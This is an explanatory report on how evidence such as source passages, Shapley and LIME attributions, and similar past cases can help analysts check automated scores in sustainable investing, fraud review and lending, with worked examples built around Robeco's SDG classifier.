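# Data-Based Explanations That Let Analysts Check Automated Scores in Finance

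## What a predicted score is and what can count as evidence for it

A predicted score is the number or class that a trained model assigns to a company, a loan applicant or a transaction. Asset managers use such scores to choose companies for sustainable funds, lenders use them to decide who gets credit, and online merchants use them to stop payments with stolen cards. Software decides many of these cases alone. In others, a human analyst reviews the case and either accepts the score or overrides it. Some firms help the analyst decide by showing a data-based explanation, meaning data that bear on the score, such as a passage from a company report, the figures that raised or lowered the score, or similar earlier cases. Testing whether this evidence helps analysts reject wrong scores and keep right ones requires being clear about what a score is and what would count as help.

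### How a classifier arrives at a score

The model behind a score is usually a classifier, a program that learns from cases whose class is already known and then sorts new cases into classes. *Harnessing the Web and Knowledge Graphs for Automated Impact Investing Scoring* (Hu, Ūsaitė and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the asset manager Robeco. Hu and colleagues started with 1,391 companies that Robeco's experts had already scored on the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that the United Nations set in 2015. The scores run from -3 (strongly misaligned with a goal) to 3 (strongly aligned). They collected text about each company and trained the classifier to link its words to the experts' scores. For a company that no expert has scored, the classifier gives each class a probability, and the most probable class becomes the predicted score.

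Lenders have long used a simpler method, the scorecard. To build one, a modeller gathers a sample, normally of at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, according to FDIC (2024), a chapter dated March 2007 for bank examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to find the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad, such as current debt or time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns a number of points, and the applicant's total is the score. Anyone can check that sum by hand, which isn't possible with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. People have developed explanation methods largely for models of this kind.

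A score becomes a decision only when it is compared with a threshold. Google's teaching material *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter that gives one email a 0.99 probability of being spam and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest purchase that the system treats as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

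Missing a fraud and blocking an honest purchase seldom cost the same. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant and estimated both costs. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase's value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. For a blocked honest purchase, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much, for an expected cost of 0.8 times the purchase's value.

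A firm that sets two thresholds creates a review band, the range of uncertain scores that it sends to analysts. The merchant's scores ran from 0 to 1000. Its system approved every payment that scored under 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejected every payment that scored over 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed those in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules had flagged. Some banks use a similar range for credit cards, which the FDIC calls a cut-off band. With a review band, analysts rarely see easy cases. A model that performs very well over all payments may perform poorly inside the band, and its performance there is what matters to analysts.

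Analysts can also misread the score itself. A score is calibrated when it matches how often the event occurs, so about 30 in 100 payments scored 0.30 should prove fraudulent. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Only about 15% of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent, although a score of 550 out of 1000, which falls in the merchant's review band, could be read as a 55% chance of fraud. A bank can test the ranking by checking whether the share of late payers rises with the predicted risk. Calibration is a stricter test because the predicted rates themselves must match the actual rates of late payment.

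### Three analysts and what "right" means for each

The sustainability analyst judges how far a company's products and conduct help or harm a given goal. Analysts work from company reports, news and records of controversies, and much of this material is incomplete or flattering to the company. *Explainable Natural Language Processing for Corporate Sustainability Analysis* (2024) reports that disclosures are so ambiguous and slow to read that analysts run short of time, and that their interpretations can be biased. Robeco's analysts have several thousand companies to assess, too many to review continuously. According to Hu and colleagues, the firm uses the expert's final verdict in most cases, so the analyst is responsible for a score that a fund may depend on.

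The fraud analyst works much faster. At the merchant studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location and type of the buyer's device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who will probably get it right but take much longer. Employers measure these analysts on speed and correctness. Decisions in the review band take about one minute on average, so analysts have little time to read evidence that does not help them decide.

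The loan evaluator decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should receive a loan. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) calls this job underwriting, and avoiding undue risk is a main part of it. The evaluator has figures from the application and the credit file, and may also be able to ask questions. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers could process only a few of the useful figures and focused on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. They treated these as red flags that showed them where to seek soft information, which can't be reduced to a figure on a form. If this holds more widely, a good explanation could help the evaluator decide what to look into next, even when it isn't enough to decide the application.

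The evidence that a score was wrong differs by task. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder disputes the charge. Missed payments reveal a bad loan, but only if the lender made the loan. No comparable event shows that a company deserved a 1 instead of a 2 on clean water, so Hu and colleagues measure their classifier's accuracy by its agreement with Robeco's experts, who could themselves be mistaken.

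### From the model in general to one score

An explanation of how a model works is not, by itself, evidence about any particular score. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, separates global explanations, which cover the whole model, from local explanations, which cover one output. The report includes a model of monthly share returns trained on 218 stocks. Across the whole model, the price-to-earnings ratio was the most important input on three different measures. According to the local explanation of a single forecast, however, the company's large market value raised the predicted return by about 0.003. An analyst who doubts that forecast should check the market value too, but the global ranking gives little reason to do so.

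*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) matches the two kinds of explanation to different audiences. In its scheme, developers, domain experts and regulators need an explanation of the whole model, while end users, such as a person whose credit card application was rejected, want the reason for one result. The reviewing analyst fits this scheme poorly, being a domain expert who has to decide a single case.

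Hu and colleagues describe their own explanations as "data relevant to a predicted score", and that phrase covers three forms of evidence. (The examples here are invented.)

- A source passage is a piece of original text together with its origin: beside a score of 3 for clean energy, the analyst reads the sentence in the company's annual report that puts wind turbines at nine-tenths of sales.
- A feature attribution lists the inputs that moved the score, with the size and direction of each contribution: a payment gained 80 points because the buyer's device was far from the billing address and lost 20 because the account was six years old.
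- A similar past case is an earlier company, borrower or transaction that resembles the present one: next to a loan application, the evaluator sees five former borrowers with much the same income and debts, one of whom defaulted.

Source passages, feature attributions and past cases are evidence of different things. A source passage is evidence about the company, and the analyst can check it by opening the report. It may be true and relevant even if it played no part in producing the score. A feature attribution is evidence about the model. It can correctly explain why a score is high even when the score is wrong, as when a distant device raises the score but belongs to a cardholder on holiday. Past cases show how comparable matters turned out, and their usefulness depends on whether they resemble the current case in ways that matter to the decision. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation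 reflects what actually produced the score, is therefore separate from relevance to the decision, and an analyst may want both.

### Trust, reliance and a count over 100 scores

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice and conclude that feelings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether someone relies on the advice well. Firms often hope that explanations will make analysts trust a model, but that trust is an attitude, distinct from how analysts act on the model's advice. The review adopts a definition of good reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Overreliance is accepting a predicted score that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right.

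Trust may even work against checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking rather than finance, found that participants who trusted the AI system more followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425) and used the underlying evidence less (correlation -0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are modest and do not show which way the influence runs. Still, a firm that measured success by trust alone could end up rewarding a screen that discourages analysts from reading the evidence. Confidence is no safer as a measure. The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues studied reported more confidence when they saw explanations, but they did not make better decisions.

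A better measure requires only counting. Suppose a model produces 100 scores, each either "fraud" or "legitimate", and 90 are right. One analyst accepts all 100. Another reads the evidence, corrects 5 of the 10 wrong scores and overturns 3 of the 90 right ones.

| | Accepts every score | Reads the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores corrected (of 10) | 0 | 5 |
| Right scores overturned (of 90) | 0 | 3 |
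| Final decisions that are right | 90 | 92 |

The second analyst finishes two ahead, with 90 + 5 - 3 = 92 right. Right scores outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so an analyst who overrode 8 scores at random would on average correct 0.8 and spoil 7.2, finishing with about 84 right. Overrides raise the total only if the analyst can pick out the wrong scores. Different overrides can also produce the same total. An analyst who corrected 2 wrong scores and overturned no right ones would also finish with 92, but would have accepted 8 wrong scores instead of 5. Sixteen of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis report the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot by itself distinguish these two analysts.

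This count of wrong scores corrected and right scores overturned is the test for the studies that follow, but it needs two refinements. The first is to weight each error by its cost. Suppose the merchant's prices apply and every purchase has the same value. If the 5 corrections stop frauds the model missed and the 3 mistakes block honest buyers, the analyst saves 15 units and loses 2.4. If instead the 5 corrections release honest purchases and the 3 mistakes let frauds through, the analyst saves 4 units and loses 9, and so does worse with 92 right decisions than the one with 90.

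The other refinement is to compare the result with how the same analyst would have done with the score alone. The gain of two comes from the analyst and the evidence together, and the analyst might have reached 92 without the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds further benchmarks, namely the human alone, the model alone, and the best result that an ideal combination of the two could reach. If the analyst and the model make the same mistakes, even an ideal combination can gain little, so a weak result is only weak evidence against the explanation.

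### What each kind of study can show

A case report on a system that a firm has built can show that the evidence is obtainable at reasonable cost and fits into the analysts' work. Hu and colleagues published such a report on Robeco's system and left a rigorous test of the explanations' usefulness to experts for later. This kind of report does not include a count of corrected and overturned scores.

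In offline tests, researchers check by computation, without analysts, whether an explanation is faithful to the model or stays stable when the input changes slightly. These tests are worth running because an explanation that fails them may mislead readers. But Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) argue in *How can I choose an explainer?* that such properties reveal little about how much an explanation helps in a specific job, so they tested explanations with working fraud analysts.

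To isolate the effect of the evidence, a researcher must run an experiment that controls who sees what and includes some decisions made with the score alone. The results also depend heavily on the participants and the task. Laypeople judging unfamiliar cases for a small fee may treat evidence quite differently from professionals, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. A field experiment inside a firm comes closer to practice. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports one at a large Asian microloan company, with the default rate as the outcome.

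Lending records cover decisions made with real money at stake, often more of them than any experiment could include. But evaluators' overrides of the score are not assigned at random, and half of the outcomes may be missing. If an evaluator approves an applicant against the score, the lender eventually learns whether the loan went bad, but if the evaluator declines an applicant whom the score favoured, there is no loan to observe. Modellers fill such gaps by reject inference, which means assuming how rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC notes that lending to them just to find out would be prohibitively expensive.

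## Scoring companies on sustainable development goals with source texts attached

University researchers and Robeco jointly built Hu and colleagues' system and described it in August 2023 in a seven-page paper for a workshop on AI and climate sustainability. The system learns from the experts' scores, so anyone judging its predictions, or the evidence shown beside them, needs to know how the experts score companies by hand.

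### How Robeco's experts score a company

Robeco scores a company on what it sells, how it operates and whether it has caused any scandals. For products, Robeco (2026) uses about 200 indicators across more than 60 industries, and many of them compare a share of revenue with a fixed threshold. A food company that earns at least 67% of its revenue from healthy food gets +2 on goal 2 (zero hunger) and goal 3 (good health). One that earns at least 20% from beef, lamb or mutton gets -1 on five goals, including climate action, and the score falls to -3 at 60%.

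Some indicators of conduct, such as five measures of gender equality, apply to every company, while others apply to one sector. A food company that relies heavily on palm oil gets -1 on goals 12 (responsible consumption) and 15 (life on land) if less than half of that oil is certified as sustainable, and +1 if at least 80% is. For scandals, the experts consider how many people or how much land the company harmed, how badly and for how long, and what it did afterwards to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. This last step can lower a score but never raise it above zero.

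A company receives 17 scores, one for each goal, and Robeco combines them using what it calls the min-max rule. If any score is negative, the lowest becomes the overall score; otherwise, the highest does. A negative score also overrides a positive one on the same goal.

An invented food company earns 70% of its revenue from healthy food and 20% from beef, and 40% of its palm oil is certified. Healthy food scores +2 on goals 2 and 3, beef scores -1 on goals 2, 6, 13, 14 and 15, and palm oil scores -1 on goals 12 and 15. Only goal 3 stays positive, and the overall score is -1. If the beef share fell to 19% and the certified share of palm oil rose to 80%, the overall score would be +2, and an analyst could check either result from those three percentages.

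Other scores depend more on judgement. There is no threshold for how severe an oil spill was, and where data are missing, Robeco relies on expert judgement and conservative assumptions. The thresholds above date from 2026, but *Robeco's SDG Framework* (Whittaker, 2022) describes the same three questions and scale, so the experts whose scores trained the classifier worked in much the same way.

### From public text to a predicted score

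Maintaining such a framework takes a lot of expert time, which Hu and colleagues set out to reduce. For companies that Robeco had already scored, they collected text from several web sources and facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a company and a product it makes.

Much of what a company publishes has no bearing on any goal, so the researchers filtered the text. In the paper's samples, the text kept from sustainability reports and company websites consists of short statements about what a company does about a particular goal, while the text kept from Wikipedia consists of sentences about products. These correspond roughly to Robeco's questions about conduct and products. The question about scandals is harder to answer from such material because companies seldom disclose their own scandals. Hu and colleagues list better detection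 of greenwashing, the practice of making a company look greener than it is, as future work.

They then trained classifiers on these data. A classifier predicts each score from the words and facts that tend to accompany it, rather than by applying Robeco's thresholds. If most companies that mention wastewater treatment have a positive score on clean water, the classifier will tend to predict a positive score for the next company that mentions it. That works when wastewater treatment is the company's main business but fails when it is a sideline. An analyst who knows this can check for that mistake.

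Hu and colleagues report that the system gives analysts access to far more information than they could normally process, at a fraction of the cost. They also planned to try more powerful language models, as long as the predictions could still be explained. Later systems have moved in that direction. For example, *A Modular Framework for ESG Prediction through Domain-Specific Language Modeling* (2026) describes one that combines the text of sustainability reports with relationships between companies.

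### What the source texts contain

The paper's appendix includes eleven passages on goal 13, climate action, each from a different company. Six come from reports and five from websites. They are samples of the collected text the system uses, and an analyst would not necessarily have seen them beside a score.

The attached passages vary a lot in quality. The passage for Cleanaway, a waste company, lists concrete measures, including managing gas from its landfills. The one for the chemicals group Solvay consists of the words "raising the bar". The one for the insurer Swiss Re breaks off mid-word.

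None of the eleven passages gives a share of revenue or a quantity of emissions, although Robeco's climate scores often depend on those figures. Under the 2026 rules, a maker of solar panels needs at least 33% of its revenue from them to get a positive score, and a power company must emit less than 335 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The passage for NextEra Energy, an American power company, is about preparing the business for the effects of climate change. It may be accurate, but an analyst cannot use it to check the predicted score against the rule.

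All eleven passages also present the company favourably, as one would expect when companies write about themselves. The passage for Enagás, which runs Spain's gas network, is about efficient use of energy, but Robeco gives companies with significant exposure to natural gas a neutral or negative score. An analyst who relied on the passage alone might wrongly raise a correct low score.

Wikipedia is more independent, but its sentences can be out of date or cover little of a company's business. The sample for International Paper describes the mills of another firm, Temple-Inland, at the time of a sale. The sample for Berkshire Hathaway covers paint and building products, a small part of the conglomerate. Neither sample gives the revenue shares that Robeco's product indicators require.

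Such passages are more useful for showing analysts what to check. An analyst who reads about landfill gas can look for the amounts on Cleanaway's website. Weak passages might also help. If the only support for a high climate score is the phrase "raising the bar", the analyst has a reason to look further. This only works if wrong scores tend to come with weaker passages than right ones, which would have to be tested.

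### What a micro-average F1 of 0.89 means

Hu and colleagues report that their best model reached a micro-average F1 of 0.89. F1 is a measure of how well a classifier finds the members of a class without including others. For one class, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases the classifier correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it misses. The micro-average adds up these counts over all classes before applying the formula. When every case has exactly one true class and one predicted class, each mistake counts once as a false positive, for the class the classifier chose, and once as a false negative, for the class it should have chosen. With 89 right answers out of 100, the result is 178 / (178 + 11 + 11) = 0.89. The micro-average is then simply the share of predictions that match the experts' scores.

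That share can be high even if the classifier is poor at finding rare classes. Suppose experts score 100 companies on one goal and find 85 neutral, 10 positive and 5 negative. A program that labels every company neutral gets 0.85. The invented classifier in the table's right-hand column gets 0.89. It mislabels two neutral companies as positive, and five positive and four negative companies as neutral.

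| | Always "neutral" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral companies found (of 85) | 85 | 83 |
| Positive companies found (of 10) | 0 | 5 |
| Negative companies found (of 5) | 0 | 1 |
| Micro-average F1 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Macro-average F1 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The macro-average is the plain mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It therefore reflects a weakness that the micro-average hides, which is that the classifier missed four of the five harmful companies. These mistakes matter most to a fund that promises to avoid such companies.

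The classifier's overall figure of 0.89 comes without a breakdown by class, but Robeco publishes some shares for the MSCI All Country World Index, a common benchmark of companies in developed and emerging markets. In August 2024, according to Robeco, 24% of the index's companies had a positive score on goal 8 (decent work and economic growth) and 33% on goal 9 (industry, innovation and infrastructure). Always answering "neutral" would therefore have been right for at most 76% of the index's companies on goal 8 and 67% on goal 9, both well below 0.89.

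This comparison is rough, because the index is not the set of companies that Hu and colleagues used, and the shares change over time. In 2022, Whittaker put the positive share at around 30% for these goals, so always answering "neutral" would score at most about 0.70 on each. But goals 8 and 9 have the largest shares of positive scores, so "neutral" would probably be right more often on most of the others. The figure of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that the system is good at finding the companies that help or harm a goal.

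F1 also does not account for the size of a mistake. Predicting 2 for a company that the experts gave 3 lowers the score as much as predicting -3, although an investor would care far more about the second error. Under the min-max rule, a single negative score decides the overall result, so a small mistake on one goal can move a company from the positive group to the negative one.

At 0.89, about two of a company's 17 predicted scores would differ from the experts' on average (17 × 0.11 = 1.9). If mistakes were independent, only about 14% of companies would have all 17 scores right. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult companies, which would make that share larger. The source texts would be worth having if they helped an analyst find the mistakes.

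Hu and colleagues describe analysts as the intended users but did not test them with the evidence, so it is unknown whether the source texts help analysts catch wrong scores. Robeco could test this with the expert scores it already has. It could hide those scores for some companies, give one group of analysts only the predicted scores and another group the predicted scores with source texts, and compare how many scores each group corrected and overturned. Most predictions are right, so the sample would need to include enough wrong ones to make the comparison informative.

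### Whose judgement the classifier learns

Even a classifier that matched Robeco's experts perfectly would reproduce one firm's view. *In partnership for the goals?* (Bauckloh, Dobrick and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2020 ratings of 1,057 companies by Robeco and four other providers (MSCI, ISS, Inrate and Vigeo Eiris). It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values above 0.8 usually count as agreement, and 0.667 is the minimum for rough conclusions. The five providers' ratings had an alpha of 0.43, compared with 0.92 for Moody's and Fitch's credit ratings of 275 bonds.

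The researchers also divided each provider's ratings into a bottom, middle and top group. All five providers agreed on a company's group in only 18.5% of cases, and about half of those companies were in the bottom group. So the providers agree more easily on which companies do badly. Robeco's ratings were closest to those of ISS, with an alpha of 0.58, and furthest from those of Vigeo Eiris, at 0.31.

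On scales from -10 to 10, MSCI gave the pharmaceutical company Johnson & Johnson 0.06 and ISS gave it 8.60, although both based their scores partly on revenue from products that contribute to the goals. Raters disagreed especially strongly about companies in healthcare, energy and basic materials. Bauckloh and colleagues suggest that companies in dirtier industries have more reason to embellish their record and that some raters may be better than others at noticing. Raters may also disagree about what role an industry should play.

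Providers disagree partly because they combine their scores differently. When a company has both positive and negative scores, ISS adds the highest to the lowest, while Robeco takes the lowest. If both used the same scale, a company with a highest score of 3 and a lowest of -1 would get 2 from ISS and -1 from Robeco. But this isn't the main cause, since agreement stayed low when Bauckloh and colleagues combined the scores in other ways.

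The disagreement is even wider when ESG ratings are included. These ratings typically assess how environmental, social and governance matters could affect a company's finances. Robeco's scores assess the company's effect on the world, so a well-run tobacco firm can get a high ESG rating and a negative score from Robeco. Mirova's *Sustainable business model ESG integration* summarises a comparison of 6,606 companies that found correlations of 31% to 67% among four ESG ratings, and of at most 33% between those ratings and two sets of scores based on the UN goals.

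Robeco defends its scores by checking them against outside judgements. It reports negative scores for most companies on the exclusion lists of large investors and for 63 of the 100 largest greenhouse gas emitters in the index. These results are some evidence for the scores, but Robeco's method may produce part of the agreement. Robeco gives a negative score to any company on its own exclusion list, which is likely to overlap with those of other investors.

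An analyst reviewing a score could call it wrong because it differs from the experts' score or because it repeats the experts' mistake. The figure of 0.89 reflects only the first kind of error. A source passage could in principle expose the second kind, for example by revealing a product line that the experts had missed. But an analyst who corrected that mistake would be marked wrong in a test that treats the experts' scores as the truth.

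### Companies that leave little text behind

Large companies publish long sustainability reports and have detailed Wikipedia entries, while a small company may have neither. This difference does not seem to affect Robeco's own scores much. He, Lohre and van Zanten (2025), in *Sustainability Matters*, examined 3,973 firms from 2010 to 2022 and found that larger firms scored slightly lower, by at most 0.065 points on a scale from -3 to 3 for each one-step increase in their measure of size. The effect shrank by at least half when they left out scandals, perhaps because large firms attract more public scrutiny. Firms with more resources for sustainability reporting did not score significantly higher, although they did in the ESG ratings used for comparison. All three authors have ties to Robeco, but a check with MSCI's scores gave similar results.

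Robeco's experts can look up a small company's revenue by product or ask someone who knows the industry, but the classifier has only the text and facts that the pipeline found. When these are scarce, it may default to "neutral", the most common class, and miss a small company that does a lot of good or harm. The analyst would struggle to notice the mistake, because there would also be little evidence to show beside the score. Reporting the classifier's results separately for large and small companies would show how serious the problem is.

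However, more text does not guarantee more agreement. Bauckloh and colleagues found that the five providers disagreed slightly more about larger companies, although the effect was only weakly significant.

### Robeco's framework now

The scores have become more important since the paper appeared. Robeco uses them in most of its mainstream share and bond strategies, according to its web page *SDG Framework*. A company with a positive overall score counts as a sustainable investment under the EU's disclosure rules for funds, and one with a negative score does not. Of the index companies that Robeco assessed, 53% had a positive overall score, 20% were neutral and 27% were negative. Most of the positive companies scored only +1, so a one-point error would change whether many of them qualify.

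Robeco puts its coverage at more than 12,000 issuers, but Whittaker gave more than 15,000 companies in 2022, and Investment International's *Robeco’s SDG scores become accessible via Bloomberg Terminal* gives more than 30,000. Robeco opened its scores to clients and academics in 2022 and to the public, including the companies themselves and campaign groups, in 2023 (Robeco, 2023). It invites their feedback. A company that objects to its score has good reason to supply the missing figures, so feedback could provide corrections that the classifier's texts can't, though companies will object more readily to low scores than to high ones.

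It is less clear what happened to the classifier. Hu and colleagues write that they deployed their models, and Whittaker reports that Robeco used language processing to read business descriptions when it extended the framework to thousands of companies. Yet in the disclosures accompanying the June 2026 framework, Robeco answers "Not applicable" to a question about using artificial intelligence to collect data or produce ratings. It lists company reports, commercial data providers, international organisations, the media and campaign groups as its sources. According to these disclosures, the scores that now determine what Robeco's funds may hold come from rules and experts, so the 2023 system is best read as a working design for supporting those rules and experts.

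## How evidence is drawn from the case itself and from past cases

Software that attaches evidence to a score has to choose a few data from many, and how it chooses determines what an analyst can learn. In an invented example, a lender's model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default from two warning signs: high credit use, meaning that the applicant has borrowed most of what her credit cards allow, and a recent late payment. The model estimates the risk as 0.10 for applicants with neither sign, 0.20 for those with high credit use alone, 0.25 for those with a recent late payment alone, and 0.50 for those with both. A loan evaluator reviewing an applicant with both signs sees a score of 0.50 and has to decide whether to accept that score.

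### Dividing a score among its inputs

The applicant's score is 0.40 higher than that of someone with neither sign, and a feature attribution divides this rise between the two signs. Credit use alone would raise the score by 0.10 and the late payment alone by 0.15, which adds up to only 0.25, so the division depends on which sign is counted first. If credit use is counted first, it accounts for 0.10 and the late payment for the remaining 0.30. If the late payment is counted first, it accounts for 0.15 and credit use for 0.25.

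The economist Lloyd Shapley solved this kind of problem in 1953, for people who have to share the gains of a joint venture. His solution is to average over all possible orders. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S count. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two signs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

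- High credit use: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.175
- Recent late payment: ½ (0.25 − 0.10) + ½ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.225

The two contributions sum to 0.40, and Shapley values always add up to the full difference in this way.

In a real model, v(S) is harder to define because the model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the ones outside S. SHAP, the best-known program for estimating Shapley values, typically uses values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. The starting point is then the average applicant instead of one with neither sign. If a quarter of applicants fall into each of the four groups, the average risk is 0.2625. Compared with that average, credit use contributes about 0.106 and the late payment about 0.131. Both divisions are correct, but an evaluator who doesn't know which comparison the screen uses could easily misread the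 numbers.

Computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. In 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 home-equity credit applications for a public contest in explainable machine learning, and researchers have tried many of the methods below on them. Each application has 23 inputs, which form about 8.4 million sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of sets or use a shortcut suited to the type of model.

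TreeInterpreter is an alternative for decision trees and random forests that needs less computation. It follows the applicant's path down the tree, notes the average risk of the training cases at each step, and credits each change in that average to the input used for the split. In the example, the path starts at 0.2625. If the tree splits on credit use first, the average rises to 0.35 and then to 0.50, so credit use gets 0.0875 and the late payment gets 0.15. If the tree splits on the late payment first, the late payment gets 0.1125 and credit use gets 0.125. Both trees give every applicant the same score, but the late payment counts for more in the first tree and credit use counts for more in the second. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging over many trees, but an input's credit still depends on where the trees tend to place it.

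An evaluator can use an attribution to decide which figures to verify first. If the late payment turns out to belong to another customer with the same name, the evaluator should correct the record and run the model again. Simply subtracting the late payment's contribution would give 0.50 − 0.225 = 0.275, but the model's score for someone with high credit use alone is 0.20. The attribution can't show whether a late payment deserves so much weight, or reveal anything the model never received, such as a new job. It also doesn't show that the applicant would be 0.175 less likely to default if she paid off her cards, because the figures describe the model's arithmetic, not what causes people to default.

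### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, doesn't divide the score at all. It creates many altered versions of the application, has the model score each one, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions that are close to the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum. LIME chooses its coefficients to minimise

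Σ π(u) [ f(u) − g(u) ]², with g(u) = a₀ + Σ aⱼuⱼ

where u is an altered version, f(u) is the original model's score for it, g(u) is the simple model's score, and π(u) is the weight for closeness. In the loan example, uⱼ is 1 if the version keeps warning sign j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient aⱼ is what the evaluator sees as that sign's contribution.

If all four combinations of signs have equal weight, LIME gives 0.175 for credit use and 0.225 for the late payment, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME is meant to describe the model near this applicant. If a version without one of the signs counts half as much as the real application, and a version without either counts a quarter as much, the best fit is 0.20 for credit use and 0.25 for the late payment.

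| | High credit use | Recent late payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with neither sign | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| LIME, closer versions count more | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| TreeInterpreter, credit use first | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.238 |
| TreeInterpreter, late payment first | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.238 |

LIME's contributions now sum to 0.45, although the true rise is 0.40, because no weighted sum can reproduce all four scores. The fitted sum gives 0.48 instead of 0.50 for this applicant and 0.03 instead of 0.10 for someone with neither sign. Shapley values always add up to the exact difference, whereas LIME's coefficients only have to fit well near the applicant. As LIME puts more weight on the closest versions, its coefficients approach 0.25 and 0.30, which is how much the score would fall if the applicant lost only the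 corresponding sign. These numbers are arguably more useful to an evaluator who doubts a single entry in the file.

But someone has to choose how fast the weights fall with distance, and nothing in the application determines the right rate. LIME also generates its altered versions at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different lists. Some versions may describe people who could not exist, such as an applicant with no credit cards and a large card balance.

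Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, make the more basic objection that the inputs that matter in the simple model may not matter in the original. They describe someone who learns they were refused for having a credit history of no more than ten years, while the same model approves another person whose history is just as short. An evaluator can still use LIME's list to decide which figures to check, and can compare the simple model's score with the real one. A large gap is a reason to ignore the list, but a small one doesn't prove that the reasons are right, because different inputs often rise and fall together.

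### Source passages that match and source passages that matter

When the data are text, the inputs may be thousands of separate words. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) point out in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* that single words are hard to interpret out of context. A whole passage is easier to judge, and software can select passages by topic or by their effect on the score.

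To match passages to a topic, the software turns the topic and each passage into lists of numbers, such as word counts, and calculates how similar the lists are. A common measure is the cosine similarity,

sim(q, t) = Σ qⱼtⱼ / ( √Σqⱼ² × √Σtⱼ² )

where qⱼ and tⱼ are the j-th numbers for the topic and the passage. The software shows the passages with the highest similarity. The classifier has no part in this formula, so the same passages about climate would appear beside a score of 3 and a score of -3. Hu and colleagues' sample passages, which they filtered for their bearing on a goal, are closest to this type. The analyst can use them to check a fact about the company, but not to find out why the score is high or low.

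To find passages that affect the score, the software removes each one and runs the classifier again:

effect(t) = f(D) − f(D without t)

Here D is the full set of text about the company, and f(D) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted. Suppose it gives an invented turbine maker a 0.80 probability of being positive on climate action. Removing the sentence that best matches the topic, "climate action is at the heart of our strategy", leaves the probability at 0.80. Removing the sentence in the annual report that gives the share of sales from turbines lowers it only to 0.78, because the chair's letter repeats the figure. Removing only the figure in the letter lowers it to 0.77. Removing both lowers it to 0.40 and changes the predicted class to neutral.

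Testing one passage at a time would therefore miss the evidence that matters most. Ramon and colleagues describe a type of explanation that avoids this, the Evidence Counterfactual. It is a minimal set of features that changes the predicted class when their values become zero. If the features are passages, the turbine maker's Evidence Counterfactual would be the two sentences about sales. The search can be long, because thirty passages form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each requires another run of the classifier.

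Removing a passage can expose a bad reason for a score. If deleting the address of the company's head office changed the class, the classifier would have learned to associate a city with clean companies, and the analyst should distrust the score. A search by topic would not find the address. But a false passage can still have a large effect on the score, and the classifier may react strangely to a text with a piece missing, because it learned from complete ones. Neither method can reveal what the collected text leaves out, such as a coal subsidiary that the company doesn't mention. A screen that displays passages should at least show the analyst how the software selected them.

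### Similar borrowers and what happened to them

Past cases can add something that attributions and passages lack, namely outcomes. The simplest way to find relevant cases is the nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far each past borrower is from the applicant and keeps the closest. A typical distance is

d(x, y) = √ Σ [ (xⱼ − yⱼ) / σⱼ ]²

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the applicant's and the past borrower's values for input j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that input, a measure of how much it varies between borrowers. Without this division, an income in dollars would swamp a count of late payments.

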